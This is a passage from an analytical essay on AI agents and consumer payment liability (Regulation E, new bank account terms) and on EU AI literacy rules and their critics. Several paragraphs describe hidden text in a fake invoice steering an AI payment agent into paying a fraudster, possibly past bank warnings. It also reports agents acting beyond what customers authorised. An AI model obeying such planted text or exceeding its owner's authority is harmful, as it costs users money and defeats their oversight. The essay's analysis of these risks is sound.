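| She gives her nephew the password to pay a bill, and he pays himself | Probably all $900 |
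| She gives an AI agent the password, and a false invoice misleads it | Unsettled: $50 or $900 |

So Ruth may be better protected if a criminal tricks her into revealing her password than if he tricks software she willingly gave it to.

Banks can argue that the agent is in the nephew's position, or that it is only a tool, like a web browser, which would make the payment Ruth's own. Ruth can argue that software is not a "person" and that she never agreed to pay a criminal. According to Colliander, no court or regulator had tested the question by late November 2026. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, a note on a law firm's website, warned banks that agents could dramatically increase what they owe under the Act. The same problem arises with credit cards under a separate rule, which caps the cardholder's loss at $50 unless the user had "actual, implied, or apparent authority" to use the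 card.

Ruth's options after the loss would also differ from those she would have if her nephew had acted for her. Agency law, which governs people who act for others, requires a human agent to be loyal and careful, and Ruth could demand the money from her nephew. That law assumes the agent can understand these duties. With software, she would have to pursue the company that made it. Participants at a 2025 symposium that the Consumer Bankers Association held with banks, technology companies and consumer advocates doubted that many customers would bring such small claims, given the cost and the arbitration clauses that block group lawsuits. The AI companies' terms may also limit what she could recover, to $100 for a free ChatGPT or Claude account.

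### What the banks' contracts now provide

In the autumn of 2026 several large American banks rewrote their terms while the law was still unclear. The table includes Robinhood, a stockbroker that offers accounts designed for AI agents.

| Company | Access for outside agents | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase, from 27 October | Nobody else may log in with the customer's details | A customer who lets an agent in anyway, even if it does something unintended |
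| Citi, from mid-November | No logging in or direct transactions | The customer, even if the AI tool leaks her login details or a hacker breaks into it |
| Wells Fargo, from 24 November | Possible, but the bank may block some tools | The customer, even if the agent exceeds its instructions |
| Robinhood | Allowed in a separate account with a spending limit and an off switch | The customer, who assumes "all risk" for the agent's orders |

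Wells Fargo's terms are the most detailed. The bank treats an agent's instructions as the customer's own and accepts no duty to check the agent's authority or monitor what it does. The customer must withdraw the agent's permission in time, keep evidence that she did and produce it if asked. She remains liable until the bank receives notice. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at the information company Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove that she told the agent to stop but it carried on. Under both the contract and Regulation E, the customer would be safest telling the bank as well as the agent.

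On 13 October, Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, announced that the bank would keep outside agents out of its accounts, citing security (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). RUSI quotes him urging customers to understand the risk of a "liability transfer".

Whether the new terms transfer liability depends on whether an agent counts as someone to whom the customer gave her password, which the law has not settled. If it does, she already bore most of these losses and the banks have only spelled this out. Wells Fargo can point to the May 2026 version of its *Online Access Agreement*, which already made customers responsible for anything done by a person they had authorised, including transactions "you did not want or intend". If an agent does not count as such a person, the terms try to move a loss from the bank to the customer, which is a risk shift in the strict sense.

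The demand for evidence is harder to defend as a restatement of the law. Regulation E requires the bank to prove that a transfer was authorised, while Wells Fargo's contract requires the customer to keep proof that it was not. Wells Fargo and JPMorgan accept that their terms apply only as far as the law allows. But Ruth is unlikely to know what the law allows, and like the Belgian phishing victims whose banks used strict clauses, she may never make a claim she could have won.

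California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (8 December 2026). Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers also expect lawsuits to test the limits of consumer protection law. A ruling on whether Regulation E covers agents would matter more than the wording of any one contract, because the federal cap would override conflicting clauses.

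### Why banks think the customer should pay

The customer picked the agent, gave it her password and decided what it could do. The bank had no part in this and cannot inspect the software. A Wells Fargo spokesperson told American Banker that the bank cannot always see when customers grant or withdraw an agent's permission, because they can do so outside its systems. If Ruth cancels her agent through the AI company's app on Monday and it still makes a payment on Tuesday, the bank sees only a login with the right password.

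Agents also weaken the protections that banks already have. A bank that doubts a payment can show the customer a warning or ask her a question. If an agent is operating the account, the agent may receive the warning instead, and the same hidden text that misled it about the invoice could lead it to continue. Banks that refunded every such loss would in effect insure other companies' software, and customers would have less reason to choose a careful agent. Barmann (2026), in *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts*, reports that banks are already seeing agents do things their customers had not authorised.

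This is a strong argument against making banks pay for everything an agent does. It is weaker for a payment like the £900 invoice, where the bank can see that money is going to an unfamiliar account, whoever gave the instruction, and can hold the payment and ring the owner. Firms can also sometimes detect agents. Rick Wurster, chief executive of the stockbroker Charles Schwab, told investors on 14 October that the firm was intercepting unauthorised agents that tried to log in for its clients, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网, in *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (2026). The receiving bank has no relationship with the agent, but it did open the criminal's account.

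Banks have a commercial reason to discourage outside agents too. American current accounts pay about 0.1 percent on average, while some online banks and investment platforms pay 3.3 to 5 percent. A customer with $20,000 in a current account earns about $20 a year, and an agent could earn her at least $660 by moving the money. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, warned in September that agents doing this for many customers at once could drain banks of cheap deposits. Charles Scharf, the chief executive of Wells Fargo, called the fear completely exaggerated, saying savers can already switch online in minutes. Banks can worry about both security and deposits, but the worry about deposits may explain why some are promoting their own assistants. According to a TechCrunch report that Colliander cites, Citi's new terms on losses do not cover the bank's own agents.

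### Proposals for dividing the loss

The big card networks protect customers more than the law requires. They promise that cardholders owe nothing for unauthorised transactions, and they let customers dispute a purchase and have the payment reversed (a chargeback). Somebody who paid a copycat shoe shop by card would have a good chance of getting her money back through a chargeback. The promise about unauthorised transactions helps less when an agent was deceived, because it again depends on whether the customer authorised the payment.

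Shops pay for these protections through the fees on each card transaction, and an agent looking for the lowest price may choose a payment method that lacks them. Suppose a shop pays $20 in fees on a card payment and $1 on a payment in stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency tied to an ordinary currency. The shop could offer a $10 discount for stablecoins and still save $9. The agent would take the discount, and the customer might learn only after a fraud that she had given up her chargeback rights. The Consumer Bankers Association warns of this danger and says it is unclear whether the federal caps apply to cryptocurrency payments.

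Google, Visa and Mastercard announced systems for agent payments in the autumn of 2025, and OpenAI and PayPal announced a partnership on checkout inside ChatGPT. The association wants the industry to go further and write private rules that bind AI developers, shops and banks, as the card networks did for cards. It considers new federal law unlikely in the short term and perhaps unnecessary. Private rules could arrive sooner than a statute, but the companies that would owe the refunds would write them, and customers would have no vote.

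Other proposals would limit what agents can do. Schwab plans to let outside AI systems read balances and investment research through a controlled channel, but not transfer money. Zor Gorelov of the consulting firm Klaros Group wants banks to verify agents as they verify new customers (Gorelov, *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'*). Verification would help a bank tell an agent from its owner, but the agent in the invoice example was genuine and would have passed.

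Brian Moynihan, the chief executive of Bank of America, wants a person to take part in authorising any transfer out of an account. Civic Shout's *Tell Big Banks*, a petition to five large banks, demands explicit approval before an agent moves money, a way to revoke the agent's access instantly, and clear procedures for resolving losses. Approval would protect against hidden instructions only if the customer saw what had changed. The message "Pay Hill Plumbing £900?" looks right even when the bank details belong to a criminal. Adding "to an account you have never paid before" gives the customer a reason to ring the plumber. But if customers have to go back to checking every invoice themselves, they lose most of the benefit of the agent.

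Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told a House committee on 15 September that AI companies should get no immunity and that making developers answer for their products was the best way to ensure safety. Applying that principle to payments would put part of the loss on the company that can make the agent ignore instructions hidden in an invoice. The developer can protect every user with one improvement, which neither the bank nor the agent's owner can do. A developer that owes at most $100 has little reason to pay for that improvement, but it would have much more reason if it owed half of every diverted payment. Some developers would probably respond by making their agents ask before paying anyone new, which would have stopped the £900 payment.

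## AI literacy in schools, workplaces and law

Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has required companies to teach their staff about AI. By contrast, chatbot companies tell users to check the answers, and banks tell customers they are responsible for what their AI agents do.

### Whom Article 4 obliges

Article 4 of the EU AI Act places the AI literacy duty on providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and on deployers, which use them for anything other than private purposes. The European Commission's *Article 4* still shows the original wording, which required both to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff and others who operate AI for them. The training had to suit the staff's experience, the setting, and the people the company would use the system on.

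Suppose a health insurer in Lisbon buys an AI system that recommends which claims to pay. The table shows who would have to receive training.

| Person | Does anyone have to train them? |
|---|---|
| Engineer at the software company that built the system | Yes, the software company |
| Claims assessor at the insurer | Yes, the insurer |
| Contractor who uses the system on the insurer's behalf | Yes, the insurer |
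| Patient whose claim the system assesses | No |
| Patient's daughter, who asks a chatbot at home how to appeal | No |

The Act's definition of AI literacy includes the patient. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, gives the definition as skills and knowledge for "providers, deployers and affected persons", including awareness of the harm AI can cause. But Article 4 doesn't require anyone to teach affected persons. The insurer only has to consider patients when deciding what its own staff should learn.

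Article 4 is therefore a system-level rule that requires an individual-level measure. It makes institutions pay for the lessons and does not shift any losses onto the people who attend them.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission published the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of proposed amendments meant to make the Act cheaper to follow. Under the amendments, the Commission and national governments would only "encourage" companies to train their staff, as William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025) explains. The Commission estimated that the amendments could save businesses up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half, €222.75 million, would come from ending the literacy duty, according to Niestadt's briefing for the European Parliament, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission did not do a separate impact assessment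 because it considered the amendments technical.

Telecoms associations welcomed the change to the literacy duty. The consumer organisation BEUC and the Standing Committee of European Doctors opposed it, as did the EU's data protection bodies, EDPB and EDPS (2026), which argued that any new duty on governments should "complement, not replace" the responsibilities of companies. The doctors wanted hospitals to keep the duty even though doctors are among the staff who would have to take the training, and a critic might expect them to fear that a hospital would use it to blame them for an AI system's mistakes.

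In March 2026 the Council, which represents national governments, largely kept the Commission's proposal. Parliament's committees kept a duty on companies (Niestadt, *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), but qualified it so that no company would have to guarantee any individual's level of literacy (law.co.il, *EU Advances Simplification of the AI Act*, 2026). The final law largely follows Parliament on this point. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

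| Version | What companies must do |
|---|---|
| Original Article 4, from February 2025 | Take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, as far as they can |
| Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Nothing; governments and the Commission encourage them |
| Article 4 since July 2026 | Take measures to support the development of AI literacy, with no guaranteed level |

A&O Shearman calls the new version an "obligation of means", a duty to take suitable steps but not to reach a particular result. The original did not require a guaranteed result either, since companies had to act only "to their best extent", but it did set a standard, which was a sufficient level of AI literacy. Suppose the Lisbon insurer gives 200 assessors a one-hour course and 120 of them then fail a simple quiz. Under the old wording, the failures would have been evidence that the level was insufficient and that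 the insurer should do more. Under the new wording, the insurer has taken a measure, and a regulator would have to argue that the course was a poor choice. It could still argue this because, as the think tank interface points out, the measures must reflect the staff's experience and how the company uses the system.

No regulator could enforce the stronger version of Article 4 before it was replaced. National Law Review reports the Commission's position that supervision would begin on 3 August 2026, eighteen months after the duty took effect. Legislators changed the wording a week before that date. In the recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they explained that strict obligations did not suit every kind of company and particularly burdened smaller ones. That concern is reasonable for a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its menus, but it is a weaker reason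 to relax the duty on an insurer.

Parliament's committees had also wanted governments and the Commission to support AI literacy in society as a whole, but Article 4 as adopted only has them support companies' efforts to train staff.

#### Training records and blame

The new duty may still matter in disputes over harm. Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, guidance from Germany's network regulator, states that companies need no certificates, standard courses or special AI officer. But it warns that a lack of AI literacy can amount to a breach of a duty of care, especially if somebody is harmed, and it recommends that companies keep records of their training. If an untrained assessor in Lisbon wrongly rejected a claim, the lack of training could count against the insurer. A warning to a bank customer, by contrast, can count against the customer.

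Training records could also protect the insurer at the assessor's expense. An attendance sheet shows that she knew the system could be wrong, but Article 4 does not settle what follows if she had only three minutes for each claim. She would fit Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", a person who is blamed when a system they had little control over fails. We don't yet know whether employers will use training records this way, since supervision has only just begun.

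#### Other rules in the same law

The Digital Omnibus relaxed the AI literacy duty and also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which include separate training duties for companies that use those systems. Under the dates that the Council and Parliament's committees both supported, stand-alone systems have until 2 December 2027 and systems built into products have until 2 August 2028. Governments using literacy in place of regulation might be expected to strengthen the literacy duty while weakening the other rules, so cutting costs for business better explains the two changes.

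The same law also bans companies from selling AI systems that make realistic sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose, as well as systems where such material is a foreseeable result and the provider has not taken adequate precautions against it. A woman whose face appears in such a video could not have prevented it by learning about AI, and the law puts the duty on companies instead. The ban does not cover the service that cloned Ruth's daughter's voice, because a fake plea for money is not sexual material, but it shows that legislators can write rules about foreseeable misuse.

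### Frameworks that list skills for individuals

Article 4 specifies which companies have to act, but most other AI literacy policy consists of frameworks that list what a learner should know and be able to do. The US Department of Labor published one for workers in 2026. The European Commission and the OECD wrote another for primary and secondary schools, and the recitals of the Digital Omnibus list it as a resource governments could use when they help companies with training.

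It is normal for a school system to have a list of skills, and the list does not by itself shift losses onto individuals. Its weakness is that it does not identify who is responsible, whereas Article 4 of the EU AI Act places a duty on providers and deployers of AI systems. A worker can learn from a framework that she ought to evaluate AI output, but not who must give her the time to do it.

In *AI Literacy*, Lund and Teel (2026) of the University of North Texas examined these two frameworks and two others, one from UNESCO and one from Pennsylvania State University. They found that all four centre on operating AI tools, evaluating the output and using it responsibly. In their view, none deals substantively with the politics of training data, participation in governance, or the conditions under which companies build AI. They conclude that the frameworks treat the learner as a careful consumer.

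Lund and Teel acknowledge that some of the frameworks aim higher. UNESCO describes students as "co-creators", the Commission and OECD want learners to be "ethical stewards" of AI, and Penn State explicitly addresses equity, labour and democracy. So the finding depends on how much treatment counts as substantive, and Lund and Teel give no test for that. Their comparison takes up a single paragraph, whereas McHattie counted passages in 17 financial workshop guides, so that other people could dispute the count.

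The finding looks too strong for training data. *Google, AI Literacy, and the Learning Sciences* (Lee, Madaio and colleagues, 2026) describes existing frameworks as covering how a lack of diversity in training data shapes a system's output, how people design these systems, and how AI helps and harms society. UNESCO's list of student competencies also includes one on citizenship. The finding is more plausible for governance. A pupil may learn that a face recognition system trained mostly on white faces makes more mistakes with Black faces, without learning who chose the photographs or how to object when the local police buy the system.

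Lund and Teel also argue that the omission reflects the interests of the institutions that write the curricula, which are "typically the same institutions that create AI systems". This explanation does not fit their examples, since none of the four frameworks comes from an AI company. Governments may share the industry's wish to see AI widely used, but that is a different claim and would need its own evidence.

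### Blaming workers for joblessness

Research on jobs makes a more direct case that AI literacy hides institutional causes. *Building Civic Strength for an AI Era* (2026), from the American research institute Data & Society, summarises a report by its researcher Anuli Akanegbu on workforce training for Black residents of Atlanta. Akanegbu studied how universities, industry, government and civil society there talk about AI. Government and industry urged people to become AI literate but did not define the term or specify the skills that workers needed. Akanegbu calls this "strategic abstraction", a deliberate vagueness that keeps changing what counts as AI literate. Akanegbu argues that it makes a mostly Black workforce responsible for its own joblessness and leaves the shortage of good jobs unaddressed.

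It is easy to believe that officials are vague about AI literacy, since experts do not agree on what it means either. It is harder to show that anyone intended the vagueness. Officials may be vague because nobody knows which skills employers will want in three years. Either way, a job seeker cannot tell when she has learned enough.

Training can look successful without reducing unemployment. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 600 jobs, and 500 of them take an AI course. Employers prefer the trained applicants and hire 400 of them, along with 200 of the others.

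| | Applicants | Hired | Share hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the course | 500 | 400 | 80 percent |
| Did not take it | 500 | 200 | 40 percent |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 600 | 60 percent |

The organisers could truthfully report that graduates were twice as likely to find work. But 400 people are still out of a job, the same number as there would have been without the course. Training reduces unemployment only if it leads employers to create jobs or fill vacancies that would have stayed empty. This happens when a skills shortage is holding firms back, so the course may be worth running, but it is not evidence that the 400 are to blame for being out of work.

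Data & Society compares AI literacy to media literacy, which it says blamed individual social media users for disinformation. Like much of the writing on financial education, the comparison describes how people talk about a problem, but it does not show that Atlanta would have done more about jobs without the training.

### Who pays for the lessons

Lee and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, describe a good deal of AI teaching that the company supports. Experience AI is a free programme for pupils aged 11 to 14 that the Raspberry Pi Foundation, a British educational charity, runs with Google DeepMind. DeepMind paid for the first lessons and advised on them, while the foundation led the writing. Google's philanthropic arm has since funded the programme's spread through 27 partner organisations in 25 countries. By the programme's estimate, it has reached 2 million learners. Google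 Research also made AI Quests, a classroom game, with Stanford University and a design studio. More than 200,000 people completed quests in the first six months.

The content does cover some of AI's weaknesses. Experience AI has lessons on bias, and players of AI Quests discover that poor data leads to poor predictions. But the examples show Google in a good light. The first quests, on forecasting floods and detecting an eye disease, are based on Google's own research, and each ends with a video in which the researchers explain how they use AI responsibly. Pupils would not learn from this that a Munich court had held Google liable for false statements in its search summaries.

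AI companies have a more obvious reason to fund lessons than the banks whose sponsorship puzzled Willis. People who learn to use AI well will probably use it more, so a company can gain from good lessons even if it doesn't fear regulation. AI companies' funding is therefore weaker evidence of an attempt to head off regulation than the banks' funding was. The prospect of more use also gives AI companies a reason to prefer lessons about using AI to lessons about when to refuse it.

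Lee and colleagues acknowledge that Google is sometimes both funder and research partner, and that power is unequal between a large company and the academics who work with it. Their account covers only Google. In another example of industry funding, OpenAI set up a $2 million fund, with Microsoft's support, for training older people. Neither example shows what share of all AI literacy teaching the industry pays for.

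### Critical AI literacy

Lund and Teel want a different kind of teaching, which others call critical AI literacy. They draw on Paulo Freire, a Brazilian educator who objected to schooling that treats students as passive recipients of facts and wanted people to learn to read so that they could change their conditions. Their version has three parts. Contextual use means using AI for one's own purposes while understanding what shapes its answers. Critical interrogation means questioning how a system frames a subject and whose knowledge it leaves out. Participatory governance means knowing who regulates AI and helping to decide the rules.

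Arthur and Willis did much the same when they asked schools to produce citizens and not just consumers. The table compares the two approaches.

| | Critical financial literacy | Critical AI literacy |
|---|---|---|
| Learner in the standard course | Someone who chooses well among financial products | Someone who uses AI answers carefully |
| What the critical course adds | How sellers set prices and what the law lets them do | Who builds the systems, from what data, under which rules |
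| Typical exercise | Acting out the purchase of a car on credit | Asking a chatbot for the main view, a dissenting view, and what its training data lacks |
| Collective action | Supporting limits on fees and loan terms | Commenting on draft laws, bargaining through a union, influencing what schools buy |
| Can learners check what they find? | Usually, by calculating the payments | Only partly, since companies rarely disclose training data |
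| Evidence that it changes attitudes | One comparison of trainee teachers | Lund and Teel offer a proposal and leave testing to others |

The comparison with finance does not hold for the chatbot exercise. A student can find the true payment on a car loan by recalculating it, but if she asks a chatbot what is missing from its training data, the answer comes from the same system, which has no list of what its makers left out, and may itself be wrong. The exercise can still teach her that a question can be framed in more than one way, but she needs disclosure from the company to learn how it built the system.

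Lund and Teel also point out that AI helps some people more than others, because the best models cost money and people with more education get more out of any model. Their own programme would also help people unequally, because it is harder to learn than a list of tips. Lessons on investment fraud and cards about chatbot risks were both most helpful to people who already knew more.

#### Is this one more task?

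A sceptic could object that critical AI literacy puts even more of the burden on the individual. Ordinary AI literacy requires a nurse to check the output, while the critical version also requires her to study the political economy of AI and reply to public consultations outside working hours.

Collective action to change a rule can take much less of people's time than individual checking. Suppose a school district gives 10,000 pupils an AI tutor, and each spends five minutes a week checking its answers. That is about 830 hours every week. Now suppose twenty parents each spend 30 hours persuading the district to buy only a tutor that links to its sources and whose maker pays for mistakes. They spend 600 hours once, and every pupil benefits, including those whose parents did nothing. Even if only one such campaign in ten succeeded, each success would take 6,000 hours on average, or about seven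 weeks of the pupils' checking.

But people have to participate, and few do. Lund and Teel mention with approval that the EU's consultation on the AI Act drew more than 400 responses, many of them from organisations. That is about one for every million people in the EU. If schools taught participation and left the rest to graduates, companies with full-time lobbyists would still write most of the responses.

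Data & Society is working with existing groups on AI literacy. Its AI Civics programme, which is to run until 2029, will prepare materials with libraries, parents and students on topics such as how a school district buys software. The idea came partly from public events at the New York Public Library in autumn 2025, where people told the organisers that they were tired of being passive consumers. People who attend events about AI are more interested in it than most, so demand may be smaller than it seemed there. The programme is too new to have results.

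Critical AI literacy avoids one part of the objection to financial education because it teaches about causes that institutions control. The other parts can still apply. Students might change as little after a critical course as after an ordinary one, and an employer could hold a worker responsible for applying what she learned in either.

### Harm to people who never used the system

Every kind of literacy described so far assumes that the learner has some contact with the AI system, but the patients in the lawsuit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict algorithm had none. The insurer denies their families' allegations and says that human reviewers made every coverage decision.

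According to the families, a patient had no answer to check and saw no warning notice. Unlike a borrower who signed the contract for a bad loan, she had not chosen the tool, and she might not have known it existed even after receiving a letter refusing care.

Knowing how to appeal would have helped her, though not enough, and she could have appealed without knowing anything about AI. By the families' figures, 900 of every 1,000 refusals would be wrong. Even if a campaign tripled the tiny number of appeals and every appeal succeeded, more than 870 wrong refusals would remain in place. The people who would have to appeal are also ill, and some may not have months to wait.

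If UnitedHealth's account is right, its reviewers needed AI literacy most. A reviewer who knows where a tool tends to fail can overrule it if she has the time and her managers accept her decision. The kind of training Article 4 requires in Europe could help reviewers gain that knowledge, but it would not give them more time or make their managers accept their decisions.

An insurer could protect patients without teaching them anything. It could tell them when an algorithm contributed to a refusal and keep paying for care until any appeal is decided, much as European banks must now refund phishing victims before arguing about negligence. It could also have independent doctors review 100 randomly chosen refusals, including those that patients didn't appeal. At UnitedHealth, the doctors would find about 90 of the refusals wrong if the families suing the company are right, and would clear the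 company if its own account is right.
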